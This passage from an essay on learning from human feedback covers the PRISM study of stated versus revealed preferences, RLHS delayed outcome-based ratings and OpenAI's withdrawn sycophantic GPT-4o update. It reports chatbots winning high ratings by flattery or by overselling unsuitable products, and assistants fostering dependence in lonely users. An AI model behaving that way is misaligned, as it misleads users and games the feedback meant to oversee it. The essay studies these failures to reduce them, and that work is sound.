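PRISM also lets researchers directly compare what people say they value with the answers they rate highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 participants who had rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, from 0 to 100. The same people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each prompt, so the researchers could compare different answers to the same person's request.

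General ratings of importance were often too similar to be useful. The average was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency. The researchers therefore looked at which qualities each person rated higher than the others.

They measured the qualities of the responses in three ways. The simplest used one feature of the text for each quality, such as how positive the wording was. Another combined twelve text features, weighted by how well each predicted participants' opinions of the responses. The last used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others considered strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on the matching text feature.

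One possible explanation is that people know what they value but don't know which features of a text convey it. Another is that the text measures were poor. Counting positive words, for example, is a crude way to measure any quality readers care about. The study can't fully separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that people lack insight into their own preferences.

Features that the survey didn't mention, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to ratings as the text measures of the seven qualities. A developer who trained only on stated priorities would leave these features out, which might be right for some of them, since a person may rate a longer answer higher without wanting length to count.

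Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight when rating responses, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Collecting instructions such as "keep it short" may therefore be better than asking people to score the importance of "helpfulness".

Knowing more about individuals barely helped predict their choices. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's combined choices raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. They also cite a study that brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and found that training on a person's own choices worked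 little better than training on everyone's.

What people say about privacy also predicts their behaviour only weakly. In the banner experiment, people who said they valued privacy highly were only seven percentage points more likely to reject cookies.

A developer could ask users for general principles and then check them against particular cases. After a user writes "be honest but kind", the developer could show how an AI judge would apply that rule to five pairs of answers, ask whether the results are what the user meant, and let the user revise the rule. This takes more time than writing one sentence but far less than rating thousands of answers, and it lets the user notice a hastily written rule before the developer trains on it.

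### Rating advice after seeing the result

A rater who judges an answer immediately has to guess how useful it will be. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a friendly answer that recommends washing a wool jumper in hot water, but would probably rate it lower after the jumper shrank.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of delayed feedback with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Under ordinary RLHF, a chatbot can get a high rating by making a product sound suitable even if it lacks something the customer needs. The researchers instead simulated what would happen after the customer followed the advice, and showed the evaluator the outcome before collecting a rating. Models trained on these later ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones, including in tests with human participants.

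The outcomes can be simulated, so the method avoids a long wait. Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method can help even when the AI itself predicts the outcomes, because the evaluator no longer relies on the impression that the answer was designed to create.

Shopping suits this method because the customer's needs are clear and a product either meets them or doesn't. Simulating the effects of advice about a divorce or a career would be much harder. If the simulation always showed blunt advice ending badly, training would reward flattery again.

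People who rate advice afterwards can also mark down good advice because of bad luck. In the delivery game described earlier, taking the tunnel was the right decision, but it sometimes led to a bad place. A rater who saw only that outcome might prefer the ordinary road. Showing raters several possible outcomes of the same advice would reduce this problem, but they would have more to read.

Asking later would help less with cookies. Researchers have reminded people what they agreed to and asked whether they regretted it, but most people never see what a company does with their data. Someone who receives an unwanted advertisement can't trace it to a banner she accepted.

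### Weighting long-term satisfaction

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This addresses a weakness of thumbs-up buttons, but the statement didn't define long-term satisfaction or explain how OpenAI would measure it.

If a company judges an assistant by how often people return, it will reward one that is useful, but also one that makes lonely users dependent on it. The company could survey users a month later about whether the assistant's advice had helped, though people who had stopped using it might not reply.

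Delayed ratings also contain less information about any particular answer. Suppose a user has 50 conversations in a month and then gives the assistant one score, the average of how she felt about each. If a change improves one of those conversations by a full point, her monthly score rises by only 0.02. If both kinds of score have a standard deviation of one point, a reliable test of the change would need about 16 direct ratings of that conversation per group, but about 40,000 monthly scores per group.

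A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect that many scores, but a research group paying its raters usually can't. Even the company would learn only whether one version of the model was better overall, and by then it might have replaced both versions.

Delayed feedback may be more useful for checking quick feedback than for replacing it. A developer could choose a random sample of conversations, ask the users to rate the answers immediately, and ask them again two weeks later whether the answers had helped. If flattering answers lose much more of their approval than candid ones, the developer can give immediate ratings less weight in the kinds of conversation where this happens.
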